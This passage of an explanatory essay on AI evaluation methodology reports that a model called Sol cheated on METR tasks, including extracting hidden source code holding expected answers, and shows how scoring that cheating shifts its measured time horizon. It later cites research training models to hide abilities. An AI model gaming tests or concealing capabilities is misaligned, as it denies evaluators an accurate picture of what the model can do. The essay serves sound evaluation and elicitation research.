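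Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks a task's rules to get a better score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
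|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The scoring rule therefore affects both Sol's result and how it compares with other models. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It believes Sol is not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

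Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants software that does what she asked. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets past the scoring program, which is useful to know but is a different skill. Leaving out the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's approach, because a model that looks up the answer isn't trying to do the task. But this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it couldn't tell how well Sol would do if it always tried. The missing data is also why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

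### Completeness within a stated bound

A description can still be complete if it is limited to a fixed set of tasks and conditions. For example, there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. Testing a model on all of them with three fixed prompts would take 2.43 million answers. This is practical, since it is less than half the number of questions in the first GPTKB crawl.

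When a domain is too large to test in full, the maker can test a random sample of tasks and claim only to know the success rate within a margin of error. If a model fails all of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at no more than about 0.3% of the domain, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. In a domain of a million tasks, it could still succeed at up to about 3,000. That hardly matters for trivia, but it could matter a great deal if the tasks are requests for help with making a weapon.

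To support either claim, the maker has to define the domain and the scoring rule before seeing any results, including how to count refusals and cheating. If the claim rests on a sample, she also needs a way to draw tasks at random from the whole domain. Automated Capability Discovery does not provide a random sample, because the tasks its scientist model proposes tend to be selected for being interesting. The maker should also publish the exact version of the model and the software that ran the tests, and have people check some of the scores.

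A claim about what can be drawn out of a model on a given budget is harder to prove. Suppose a developer says that nobody who spends $10,000 can get its model to answer more than 10% of a certain set of 1,000 questions. The developer can test all the questions, but it can't try every possible prompt, scaffold and set of training data. It can only show that capable people searched hard for a way to exceed 10% on that budget and didn't find one.

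Such evidence is stronger if several teams work independently, each spends the full $10,000, and their results stop improving well before the money runs out. The developer could also test whether the teams would have found the ability if it were there. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities, and the developer could give each team such a model without telling them which ability it hides. If a team spends $10,000 without finding the hidden ability, its failure to find an ability in the real model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent.
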